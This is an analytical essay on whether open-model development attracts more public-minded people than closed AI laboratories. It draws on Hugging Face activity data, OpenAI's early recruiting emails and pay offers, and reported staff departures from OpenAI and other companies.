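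Continuing the example, suppose that 60% of the people who really want to benefit the public would accept this task, compared with 20% of the others. Then 32% of people on open projects and 32% at closed laboratories would accept it, which correctly shows that the two groups have the same motives. Looking only at the people who claimed to be working for the public benefit would be misleading. About 41% of those on open projects would accept the task, compared with 47% at closed laboratories, because more of the open group exaggerated.

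The offer would have to be equally easy to accept in both places. An employee with a deadline might refuse a task that a volunteer with a free weekend would accept, so the researchers would need to give everyone the same amount of paid time for it. They would also have to hide the task's purpose, or people might accept it to look altruistic.

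## What repositories, publications and careers show about who takes part

Activity records avoid some problems of surveys, such as leaving out developers who upload models but would not answer a questionnaire. But most available records count downloads, uploads and comments, which can give a misleading picture of the people behind them.

### Downloads and contributors on Hugging Face

Much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, datasets and small demo apps called "spaces". Each model has a repository, a page with the model's files and a log of every saved change, or "commit". Other users can download the files, comment on them or propose changes. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the site grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025.

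*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) reports that 1% of models on Hugging Face receive 99% of downloads, and that 71% have none. It uses records on 348,181 public models, collected in October 2023. The download figures probably cover a single month, because the site's standard count covers the previous 30 days, as Linåker and colleagues note. If so, a model that was popular in 2022 but no longer in use a year later would be counted as having no downloads.

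The pattern seems to have lasted. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand account of Hugging Face's own figures, reports that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

The work that goes into models is much less concentrated than the downloads. Osborne and colleagues also calculated how many models it takes to account for 80% of each kind of activity:

| Activity | Share of models that accounts for 80% of it |
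|---|---|
| Downloads | Less than 1% |
| Likes | Less than 1% |
| Discussions | 10% |
| Commits | 30% |

So the 1% figure describes whose models people use. It doesn't mean that 1% of developers do nearly all the work.

Most developers on the site work alone. 87% of the models had only one contributor, and 89% of about 100,000 developers had never worked on the same model as anyone else. Osborne and colleagues counted two people as collaborators if both had saved changes to the same model, even if they had never been in touch, so direct collaboration may be rarer still.

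But the site doesn't record all collaboration. More than 1,000 people helped to build BLOOM, the BigScience Workshop's model, yet Osborne and colleagues found only 18 contributors in its repository. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) counted 22, perhaps because Osborne and colleagues merged duplicate accounts. Either way, the log omits about 98% of the people who worked on one of the largest open collaborations in AI. It leaves out anyone who never uploaded a file to that page, even if they spent months collecting text in a neglected language.

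### Moving from one model to the next

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) found in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* that developers quickly move on to new models. They collected the comments and proposed changes that users posted on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024. Nearly 248,000 accounts had published 1.1 million models, but only 8.5% of the models had attracted any discussion. The average discussion involved about two people, and activity on a model lasted about six weeks. Interest fell most steeply in the models that had attracted the most people.

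Choksi and colleagues looked at groups of related models to see where the activity went. One group was models that work with MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips. Comments surged when a model came out, fell to almost nothing, then surged again around the next release. Many came from people having trouble running the model on their computers. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) found a similar pattern on a public leaderboard for language models, where much of the experimentation switched to each new release from a popular developer.

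Choksi and colleagues call these communities "nomadic", but their charts show activity without tracking individuals. Suppose 100 people comment on a model in January and 100 comment on its successor in March. The chart would look the same whether 80 people or only five commented on both. Eighty returning commenters would form a stable community that could pass on good habits, such as testing a model before sharing it, whereas if only five returned, most commenters would be passing through.

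Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a forum where people discuss running models on their own machines. Between March 2023 and January 2025, 61,408 people commented there, an average of about 12 comments each. In a sample of busy threads, the typical participant commented only once, and a small core wrote a large share of the comments. The forum has lasted longer than many of the models discussed there, but most participants may be occasional visitors. The sample covered only selected topics, so someone who commented once in it may have been more active elsewhere on the forum.

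Geneformer, a model of how genes behave, is one model that has kept its community. Researchers use it in their own scientific work, and outsiders have made substantial technical improvements to it. On most other models, outsiders mainly improve the documentation. Choksi and colleagues argue that outsiders can do little else once a model is finished, because its developers would usually rather use their computing power to train a successor than to update it.

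### Companies, universities and individuals

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had access to Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. These are the shares of downloads by type of developer:

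| Type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individuals | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Individuals gained most of the share that companies lost, while universities stayed at about 9%. Much of the change followed the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Thousands of people began making small add-ons that adapted it to a particular artistic style. Making an add-on took far less computing power than training a model.

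The table seems to cover only the most popular models, namely the 2,875 that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Together they account for 49.6% of downloads. (Hugging Face's 2026 report gives the same 49.6% as the share of just 200 models, which would mean far more concentration. This looks like a misreading of the study.)

These are shares of downloads, so they don't show that 39% of open developers are individuals. "Individual" also means only that the account doesn't belong to an organisation. Osborne and colleagues found that one individual, who worked for the company Stability AI, had made five of the 100 most used models in spaces. Some of the apparent shift from companies to individuals could therefore involve people who work in the industry.

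The shares also depend on who is credited with downloads of an adapted model. Suppose people download a company's model 20 times from its own page and 80 times from the page of a hobbyist who has compressed it. The company's share is 20% if each download counts towards whoever uploaded the files, and 100% if it counts towards whoever trained the original. Longpre and colleagues use both methods and consider both valid. The first better shows who is active, and the second better shows whose training decisions affect users.

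Companies have a larger role by other measures. Five companies (Meta, Google, Stability AI, OpenAI and Microsoft) and Fudan University built 32 of the 100 models that people used most in spaces. Longpre and colleagues also cite research that traced 96% of recent AI advances to industry. Companies can account for nearly all the major advances but only 37% of downloads if individuals adapt company models and upload the results.

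According to research cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the number of developers with an open-weight model has risen faster since 2023 than the number with a closed one. This may be partly because publishing an open-weight model can be as simple as uploading a file, whereas a closed developer has to run a service.

### The rise of Chinese developers

Estimates of the Chinese share of downloads differ widely. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for models created between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of the United States at 15.8%. In March 2026, Hugging Face put it at 41% for the past year, without explaining how it had counted.

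The difference may come mostly from models with no clear nationality. In Longpre and colleagues' figures, 57.6% of downloads are of models from individuals and international online groups, which are not tied to a country. China's 17.1% is about 40% of the remaining 42.4%, close to Hugging Face's 41%. Hugging Face's figure may therefore be a share of only the downloads it could assign to a country. The two figures also cover different periods, and crediting adapted models to their original developers would change China's share.

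Usage figures show a similar pattern. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer with the most requests on OpenRouter, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because its users and selection of models are limited, and it favours models that people can't easily get elsewhere.

Much of the growth came from existing companies. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, large technology companies moved first, followed by start-ups and then companies from other industries.

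Baidu had favoured closed development, and its engineers became open developers when the company changed its policy. A count of open developers would have risen sharply, but the increase would not show whether openness attracts a particular kind of person.

### The few who train models and the many who adapt them

The "open community" consists of two populations. One trains base models, the general-purpose models that everyone else starts from. It is fairly small and probably mostly salaried, judging by who owns the models. Lambert gives nine developers as examples of open-weight and fully open development, and six are companies: Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Hugging Face. The other three are the non-profits EleutherAI and Ai2, which may also pay many of their staff, and the Marin project. These nine are examples rather than a full count.

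The other group adapts the models that the first group releases. By Hugging Face's count, people have made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, or over 200,000 counting every model with Qwen in its labels. Some people train a model further on medical or legal text, and others give it a new artistic style or personality.

Many of those who adapt models only make them easier to run. They usually do this by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Three groups that specialise in repackaging models this way, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, didn't train the models they distribute, but they account for over 22% of recent downloads, compared with 14% for DeepSeek and Qwen combined.

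The size of downloaded models also suggests that most people who adapt models have modest equipment. In 2025, the mean size was 20.8 billion weights but the median was 406 million, because a minority of users with powerful machines pulled up the mean.

A survey of "open developers" can mislead because far more people adapt open models than train them. Suppose 1,000 people train open base models and 250,000 adapt them, and that 30% of the trainers and 60% of the adapters work mainly for the public benefit. The combined figure would be 59.9%, about twice the figure for the trainers, who decide what data to train a model on, how capable to make it and which safety tests to run.

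The two populations also do different work. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research on Hugging Face which found that people mostly change models to improve performance, whereas maintenance of ordinary software focuses on fixing bugs and adding features. This gives little support to Bostrom's idea that outsiders put more of their effort into safety. But "performance" is a broad category that might include making a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably.

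### Why pre-training stays selective

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Linåker and colleagues found that participation in open projects is usually selective at this stage and broadens after release. They explain who can contribute by how easy access is, how much expertise the work needs, how easily it can be divided, and who controls it, all of which make pre-training difficult to contribute to.

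Cost is the most obvious barrier. A programmer can test a change to ordinary software on her laptop, and the project can undo it if it doesn't work. Testing a change to pre-training means training a model. Suppose the full training run costs $5 million and a small trial costs 1% of that, or $50,000. If 200 outsiders each suggest one change, trying them all costs $10 million, twice as much as the full run. Someone has to choose which ideas to test, even in a project such as Marin, which can let anyone propose an experiment but can't give everyone the computing power to run one.

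Training a model is also hard to divide. Programmers can fix different parts of a program and combine their changes line by line, but there is no equally simple way to merge copies of a model trained on different texts, each with billions of changed numbers. Volunteers can more easily help with tasks around the training run, such as collecting data and writing tests.

Choksi and colleagues point out that a trained model hides the individual choices that went into it. This may also give outsiders less reason to volunteer for pre-training, since their contributions would do little for their reputation.

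Some teams prefer to work without outsiders. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* found that even teams who publish their models often don't invite others to join. But training is so expensive that even a project that wanted outside contributors would have to be selective. The small group that trains open models is therefore likely to resemble the staff of closed laboratories in some ways, because both need specialised skills and an employer or sponsor with a lot of computing power.

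### What papers and career histories can add

Papers list people who do not appear in repositories, and career histories show where those people studied and worked. Together, these sources could in principle show whether open and closed laboratories hire people with different backgrounds.

Closed laboratories have reasons not to publish, so papers give an incomplete picture of who works there. If an open laboratory lists everyone who worked on a model and a closed one publishes only its safety research, comparing authors would overstate the share of safety researchers at the closed laboratory. Even among organisations that publish, a paper's popularity is a poor guide to who is doing the research. Hugging Face reports that most of the organisations behind the most upvoted papers on its site are large Chinese technology companies, but that ranking depends on the tastes of people who use a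 website for open models.

Career histories also have gaps, because researchers often assemble them from online profiles, which some people never update and others don't have. If Chinese researchers are less likely to keep profiles on American networking sites, the data will cover DeepSeek's staff less well than OpenAI's. A difference in education between the two staffs could also come from differences between China and the United States rather than from openness.

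Career histories are most useful for separating who joins from who stays. Suppose an open laboratory hires 50 idealists and 50 careerists. Each year 90% of the idealists stay, but only 70% of the careerists do. After three years about 36 idealists and 17 careerists remain, so 68% of the remaining staff are idealists. Someone who looked only at the current staff might conclude that openness attracts idealists, even though the laboratory hired equal numbers of each. Researchers could correct that mistake with records of when people joined and left, provided they had some other way to tell who was an idealist.

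Staying isn't a reliable sign of commitment either. People may stay because their shares are rising in value or because nobody else has made them an offer. A move from a university to a company is just as ambiguous, because the researcher may want a higher salary or may be unable to train a large model anywhere else.

### Whether talent or money limits American open models

On a podcast about Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia, Jordan Schneider asked why no American company had simply spent a few billion dollars to build an open model as good as the best Chinese ones. Huang had been the leading American backer of open models. "It's not money, it's talent", replied Dylan Patel, chief executive of the research firm SemiAnalysis. He said that most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that the rest are scattered across a hundred start-ups. Lambert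 (2026) quoted the exchange in *Open-source AI without Jensen* in November and agreed completely with Patel.

Patel is well placed to hear who works where, but this was his impression as an analyst, and he gave no career data to support it. He argued that Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have regularly fallen behind Chinese laboratories despite spending more, which is a good reason to doubt that money is enough. Google DeepMind and Meta are also on his list of places where the most talented people work, so their difficulties suggest that talent isn't enough either.

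Moonshot AI is a better example for Patel. He thinks its staff are probably as skilled as those at American laboratories, and it has built the best open-weight model with much less computing power. This suggests a strong team can partly make up for a shortage of chips. But Moonshot still trails the best closed models, and Patel himself calls its shortage of computing power a big deficit. Mertens and colleagues also found that computing power explains most of the performance of leading models, which makes it hard to accept that only talent matters.

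Amazon, a rich company outside Patel's four, provided a partial test when it released Ergo less than three weeks after Lambert's post. In Raschka's comparison, Ergo was the best American open-weight model but scored a little below Moonshot's, the best open model overall. This is one model on one index, and Amazon may have hired excellent researchers whom Patel overlooked.

Another difficulty is that money can buy talent. Fortune reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. Hiring 100 people at that rate would cost roughly $1 billion a year. Schneider's "few billion dollars" would cover that for a year or two but leave much less for chips. The obstacle is money if the researchers would move for equal pay, and still largely money if they would refuse because the new laboratory had too little computing power. Talent is a separate limit only if enough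 of them would refuse even with the same pay and computing power, perhaps because they want to stay with their colleagues or think that releasing a powerful model is dangerous.

Lambert also writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much computing power that start-ups struggle to get chips, and he expects that much of Nvidia's funding for open models would end without Huang. He thinks Nvidia's open-model project, Nemotron, has strong people and the right level of ambition but hasn't yet succeeded. In his view, even billions of dollars and a solid team may not be enough without "something special".

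Google, OpenAI and Meta, three of the four companies on Patel's list, have also released some open-weight models. If one of them published its best model tomorrow, American open models would improve at once without any researcher changing jobs. The concentration of talent therefore holds back American open models only because the companies that employ these researchers keep their best work closed, though Patel may be right that a new open laboratory would struggle to hire the people it needs.

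### Private use, unpublished work and motive

Once someone has downloaded a model, Hugging Face can't see what happens to it. A company that serves millions of customers with a model might have downloaded it only once, fewer times than a hobbyist who tries ten versions and abandons them all. Software also downloads models. One popular program fetches a small, outdated model whenever its developers test a new version, and The AI Wire reports that AI coding agents have become a noticeable source of traffic. Lambert says the most valuable uses of open models take place on private systems, which makes their economic importance very hard to measure.

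Public records also leave out work that people keep private. A bank that trains an open model on its customers' letters is unlikely to upload the result, and so is someone who removes a model's safeguards for personal use. The records therefore probably overstate the importance of people who like to share, whose motives may differ from those of people who don't. Closed laboratories leave nearly all their work unpublished, so there are no similar counts of uploads and comments for their staff.

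The largest gap in these records is why people contribute. If two people uploaded the same compressed model on the same day, one to help students with cheap laptops and the other to gain followers, their log entries would look identical.

Researchers could narrow this gap by linking surveys to the records. They could ask a random sample of account holders about their motives, with separate samples for people who train base models and people who adapt them. Because the site records everyone's activity, they could check whether people who replied had uploaded more, or stayed active longer, than people who didn't. This check wasn't possible in the surveys of open-source programmers that relied on public links, because nobody knew who had seen the link but not answered.

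## Laboratories that opened or closed, and who came and left

Some AI laboratories have become more open or more closed over the past decade, so we can look at who joined or left around each change. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because many of its founders' emails became public after one of them, Elon Musk, sued the company. The case is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's pay, size and legal structure changed along with its openness.

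### How OpenAI used openness to recruit

OpenAI (2015) launched as a non-profit. It promised to share any patents with the world and to "strongly encourage" its researchers to publish their papers and code, but it didn't promise to release everything.

OpenAI's launch announcement was partly meant to recruit researchers. Three days earlier, Musk wrote to his co-chair Sam Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Greg Brockman, who was handling the job offers, wanted wording that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter more to the best people. The published version kept this hope but replaced the remark about pay with one about the work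 being difficult.

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, warned Musk that releasing AI openly wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and linked to Scott Alexander's essay about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted part of the argument in a reply to his co-founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the reply from the court record. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

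Sutskever therefore expected openness to attract researchers, and expected OpenAI to become less open later. He was writing privately to colleagues, so he had little reason to pretend. But the email is evidence only of what an employer believed about recruits, and he may have been wrong. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in its public reply to Musk's lawsuit, but the quotation in the main text ends just before the words about recruitment.

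Careful recruits could have learned that OpenAI's openness might not last. In November 2015, Altman planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and to mention this in researchers' contracts. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in a draft answer for the magazine Wired that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later. Recruits probably could not have learned, however, that OpenAI was open partly to attract them.

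The announcement excited Miles Brundage, who later advised OpenAI's leaders on policy. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he recalls staying up all night to write down his thoughts about it. He had already decided to devote his life to something like OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, benefits everyone. He mentions the mission rather than openness, though openness may have been part of the attraction.

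### What the first recruits gave up

OpenAI first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year each, plus a small stake in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm that was supporting the project. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them all large counteroffers. He told Musk that the staff were motivated by the mission, but he wanted to raise their pay anyway to show that OpenAI would look after them. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary and asked everyone to promise to ignore other offers.

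In February 2016, Brockman listed what several researchers were earning or could earn elsewhere. The OpenAI figures below include a $125,000 annual bonus that staff could take in cash instead of stock:

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's terms | Difference at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba, already at OpenAI | $1.25 million (Facebook, spoken offer) | $400,000 | $850,000 less |
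| John Schulman, already at OpenAI | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $400,000 | $150,000 more |
| Ian Goodfellow, interviewing | $765,000 (Google) | $400,000 | $365,000 less |
| Andrew Tulloch, considering an offer | $800,000 (Facebook) | $300,000 | $500,000 less |

The founding staff made unequal sacrifices. Zaremba gave up a great deal if Facebook would have honoured its spoken offer. Schulman gave up some salary when he agreed to join for $175,000, but after the raise he probably earned more than DeepMind would have paid him, even if he had negotiated its offer up to $300,000, as he thought he could.

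Pay mattered to the people OpenAI was still trying to hire. Goodfellow said it wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco area. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the large pay cut. Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month while Google paid about $11,000, and Musk told him to offer more.

These are offers to the same person, like the ones in Stern's study of biologists, so OpenAI's lower offer can't be explained by it hiring less able people. But the $850,000 doesn't measure how much Zaremba valued openness, because Facebook, Google and DeepMind were also publishing a lot of their research, and a researcher who mainly wanted to publish could have done it there for more money. OpenAI differed from them more in being a non-profit, in its mission, and in letting early staff shape a new laboratory.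 The stock also had some appeal. Brockman estimated that a $125,000 bonus taken as stock would be worth about $750,000 by the time staff could sell it, eight years later.

### Why OpenAI became more closed

In February 2016, Sutskever thought that AI lacked key ideas, that such ideas came from top people, and that large computer clusters mattered less. If he was right, openness was valuable to OpenAI because it might attract those people.

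He soon came to see computers as more important. During 2017 OpenAI was building a system to play the video game Dota, which needed far more computing power than the founders had imagined. According to a timeline OpenAI published, Sutskever told Musk that July that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. The founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk in total and a little over $90 million from other donors. In late 2017 the founders decided to create a for-profit company.

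A laboratory that needs money can still publish its work, but investors expect revenue, and a company can usually charge more for a model that competitors can't copy. OpenAI gave this account while defending itself against Musk, so it had a reason to stress computing costs, but emails from the time support the account.

By March 2023, OpenAI was disclosing very little about its best models. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Asked that year why OpenAI had stopped sharing its research, Sutskever said "Flat out, we were wrong", in an interview quoted by Boucher in *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*. He argued that releasing extremely powerful AI would be unwise. This was harsher than his 2016 email, which called sharing the right policy for the time being, though he had always expected OpenAI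 to become less open.

Several other things had changed at OpenAI by then or changed soon afterwards. The early staff figure comes from an undated mission statement in which OpenAI still described itself as a non-profit that published its research:

| | Early years | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff encouraged to publish papers and code | Few details about the main models |
| Structure | Non-profit | For-profit side increasingly dominant |
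| Size | 60 researchers and engineers | About 1,700 employees (2024) |
| What the leaders thought they lacked | Ideas and talented people | Computing power and money |
| High pay | $400,000 for founding staff | More than $10 million for some researchers |

So becoming closed didn't stop OpenAI from hiring. It might have hired better people if it had stayed open with the same money and computers, but it probably couldn't have raised as much money that way.

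### Who left OpenAI, and where they went

OpenAI's March 2024 post replying to Musk's lawsuit listed Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba among its authors. All five were at OpenAI at its launch and still there a year after the GPT-4 report. Zaremba had turned down the largest known offer in order to join, yet he put his name to a defence of not sharing the science. Openness seems unlikely to have been his main reason for joining, although by 2024 he could have had financial reasons to stay.

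Many others left over the next two years. These are some of the departures for which the person, or someone close to the events, has given a reason:

| Person | When they left | Reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | 2024 | Safety had become less important than products | Joined Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2024 | To focus on safe AI | Founded a company |
| John Schulman | 2024 | To focus on safe AI | Joined Anthropic |
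| Suchir Balaji | 2024 | Copyright, and doubts about whether chatbots do more good than harm | Criticised OpenAI in public |
| Miles Brundage | 2024 | Limits on publishing, and a wish for independence | Independent policy research |
| Tom Cunningham | 2025 | Economic research was no longer impartial | Joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models |
| Jerry Tworek | January 2026 | To do research that was hard to do at OpenAI | Planned to work on models that keep learning |
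| Andrea Vallone | By early 2026 | An "impossible" task, according to people familiar with her exit | Joined Anthropic |

None of these reasons is that OpenAI had stopped releasing its best models. Leike, Schulman and Vallone moved to Anthropic, which is also closed, whereas people who left because OpenAI was too closed would presumably have looked for somewhere more open. Sutskever had himself argued for being less open. But these are prominent people whose departures made the news, and an engineer who quietly left to work on open models wouldn't be on the list.

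The departures of Brundage and Cunningham are the best evidence that closing drives people away, but they objected specifically to limits on publishing. Brundage wrote in his departure post, quoted by Business Insider, that "the constraints have become too much", although he thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry. He also left because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from an AI company.

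*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years, and it was now disbanding his team and moving the team's economists to a new boss. These changes may have contributed to his decision to leave, though he didn't mention them as a reason and still encouraged other people to work at OpenAI if they took its culture seriously.

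Cunningham complained to colleagues that the economic research team was in effect doing advocacy for OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wired report, at least two employees quit because the company had become reluctant to publish negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace.

Cunningham left in the same year that OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. Linåker and colleagues note that OpenAI used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the models and use them commercially. So OpenAI was releasing the weights of some models while its economists were complaining that it had become less open about their findings. Releasing weights doesn't make it easier for the company's economists to publish results that embarrass it.

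Tworek's complaint was about resources. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report based on ten current and former employees, OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing power, and those not working on language models were often refused or given too little. Tworek had been at OpenAI for seven years and led its work on reasoning, but the leadership reportedly turned down his requests for more computing power and staff. OpenAI's chief research officer disputed the report, saying long-term research still received most of the company's computing power. If the employees are right, a closed laboratory with huge data centres can still lose researchers who don't get enough computing power for their own work.

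People also resign on principle from companies that release their models. Ed Newton-Rex, the head of audio at Stability AI, quit in November 2023 because he objected to training on copyrighted work without permission. Stability AI had released the weights of its image generator, but this did not address his objection. Balaji later made a similar complaint about OpenAI.

Departures can also change the mix of people at a laboratory less than hiring does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained, and that the others had been "individually giving up". In the year after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, the company also grew by nearly 1,000 employees, to about 1,700. Combining these figures gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered:

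- 30 safety staff out of about 700 employees is 4.3%.
- 30 out of 1,700 would have been 1.8%, if nobody had left.
- 16 out of 1,700 is 0.9%.

Most of the fall comes from the company's growth. The figures cover slightly different dates, rely on one former employee's estimate, leave out people who work on other kinds of safety, and may miss new safety hires. But they resemble the dilution that Bostrom thought openness might cause in a careful group, although here the dilution came from a closed company's hiring. Kokotajlo thought people were leaving because OpenAI was becoming more commercial, which is also why it was hiring so many others.

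### Meta, and the Chinese companies that release weights

Meta's public case for releasing its Llama models was that wider use would help make them better, and Linåker and colleagues quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying he wanted everyone to use Llama for that reason. They also cite a leaked memo in which Google developers warned that their company had "no moat" against open-source AI and should try to get outside developers to build on its work. A company that does this gets help from people it hasn't hired, so it has less need to attract them as employees, and they can contribute without caring about its mission.

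Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Seven months later, Dylan Patel still named Meta's TBD lab as one of the four places where most of the best researchers work. This suggests that openness wasn't the main thing keeping researchers at Meta, but it's only mild evidence, because Patel wasn't discussing who had left, Meta had released a smaller Muse model in August, and researchers who disliked the change may have stayed for the pay or the computing power.

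It's hard to tell whether openness attracts staff to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, or whether these companies are open because they're behind. Lerner and Tirole's account predicts the second, since a company that trails the leaders has less to lose by giving its model away. But a company might release its weights because it's behind and find that this also helps it recruit.

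Releasing weights may also cost these companies less revenue than one would expect. Lambert argues that companies running open-weight models for customers compete little on price while chips are scarce. He thinks DeepSeek's release of its DeepInfer software showed how large the profit margins can be. A company could then publish its weights, earn money by running the model, and pay its researchers well, so people wouldn't need to be especially altruistic to work there.

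Alibaba may offer a better test of whether openness matters to Chinese researchers, because it withheld the large version of Qwen 4 after releasing many earlier models. If its researchers cared a lot about openness, some of them should be moving to Moonshot or DeepSeek. All three companies are in China, so this comparison would avoid the differences in nationality and visas that complicate comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI. Researchers would still have to check whether those who moved also got more pay or computing power.

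### Volunteer projects and borrowed computers

EleutherAI and the BigScience Workshop recruited people without competing on salary. Linåker and colleagues describe EleutherAI as a grassroots project whose stated aims were transparency, academic freedom and public benefit. It produced the Pythia models and software that other groups use to train and test their own models. BigScience described itself in similar terms, but its contributors also came to learn skills and publish research.

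BigScience had more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations. Many of them presumably could take part without giving up a job or university post, so their decision was very different from Zaremba's. Someone who joins a project for a few hours a week risks little, so taking part is weak evidence of strong commitment. This may also be why BigScience could attract so many people, since an open project can use researchers who wouldn't leave Google even for twice their salary.

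The volunteers didn't have a supercomputer, so they relied on the French government's subsidy to train BLOOM. Without it, they could still have collected text and written tests, but they probably couldn't have trained the model. Although they could choose whether to join or leave, the government had more influence over whether the model would exist. The same is true to some extent of any open project that trains large models on borrowed computers, however democratic it is otherwise.

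OpenAI looked for cheap computing power when it was a small non-profit. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million of computing for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would advise Microsoft on what to offer in its cloud service.

### Depending on one patron

OpenAI learned early the risk of depending on one donor. At its launch it announced $1 billion in commitments from several backers, and Musk had privately promised to cover whatever the others didn't. According to OpenAI, he withheld funding in late 2017 while they were negotiating control of the planned for-profit company, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and running costs. Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI gave this account while Musk was suing it, but nobody disputes that the company had to find most of its money elsewhere.

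American open models recently faced a similar problem when Jensen Huang left Nvidia. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as chief executive and from the board, and that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, would run the company until it found a successor. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports that press coverage of his private life had put him under pressure.

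Lambert thinks Nvidia still has a financial reason to support open models. If a few large AI companies bought most of its chips, they could design their own and cut into its profits. Open models help keep more customers in the market. But he describes the scale of the funding as Huang's personal bet, and credits Huang with protecting open models from politicians who might want to restrict them. He also thinks the people leading a movement are the best at attracting talent to it.

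If Lambert is right, some researchers may have come to open models because Huang made the work well funded and politically safe, rather than because they cared about openness. Lambert builds open models himself and wrote soon after the resignation, so he had reasons to be alarmed. Nvidia's board said it expected the company's plans to continue without interruption, but didn't mention open models.

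Researchers could learn more about motives from Huang's resignation than from OpenAI's turn to closed models, because the reported reasons for the resignation had nothing to do with openness. Suppose Nvidia cuts the budget of Nemotron, its open-model project, and 40 of 100 researchers leave. If most of the 40 take lower pay to join Ai2 or another open project, that would suggest they value openness. If most go to Anthropic or OpenAI for higher pay, the funding had probably kept them in open work. The test would be imperfect because Lambert also expects rivals to try to poach Nvidia's staff while the company is unsettled, whatever happens to Nemotron.

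### How much of the movement openness explains

Openness seems to help with hiring most when a laboratory is new and has little else to offer. In 2015, OpenAI had no products, few computers and salaries well below its competitors', and its leaders thought sharing research would help them hire. They still raised everyone's pay the day after the launch. Once OpenAI had a successful product, it could offer high pay, valuable shares and the chance to work on a leading model, and it hired far more people after it became closed than before.

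A new laboratory can therefore use openness to recruit a team and then become closed without losing most of it. By then the staff have colleagues they like and perhaps shares they can't yet sell. They may also have come to agree with the change, as Sutskever had before it happened. If openness does attract more altruistic people, a laboratory that used to be open could still employ many of them, while one that releases its weights today might have hired its staff when it was closed. A survey that sorted laboratories by their current policy would misclassify both groups of staff.

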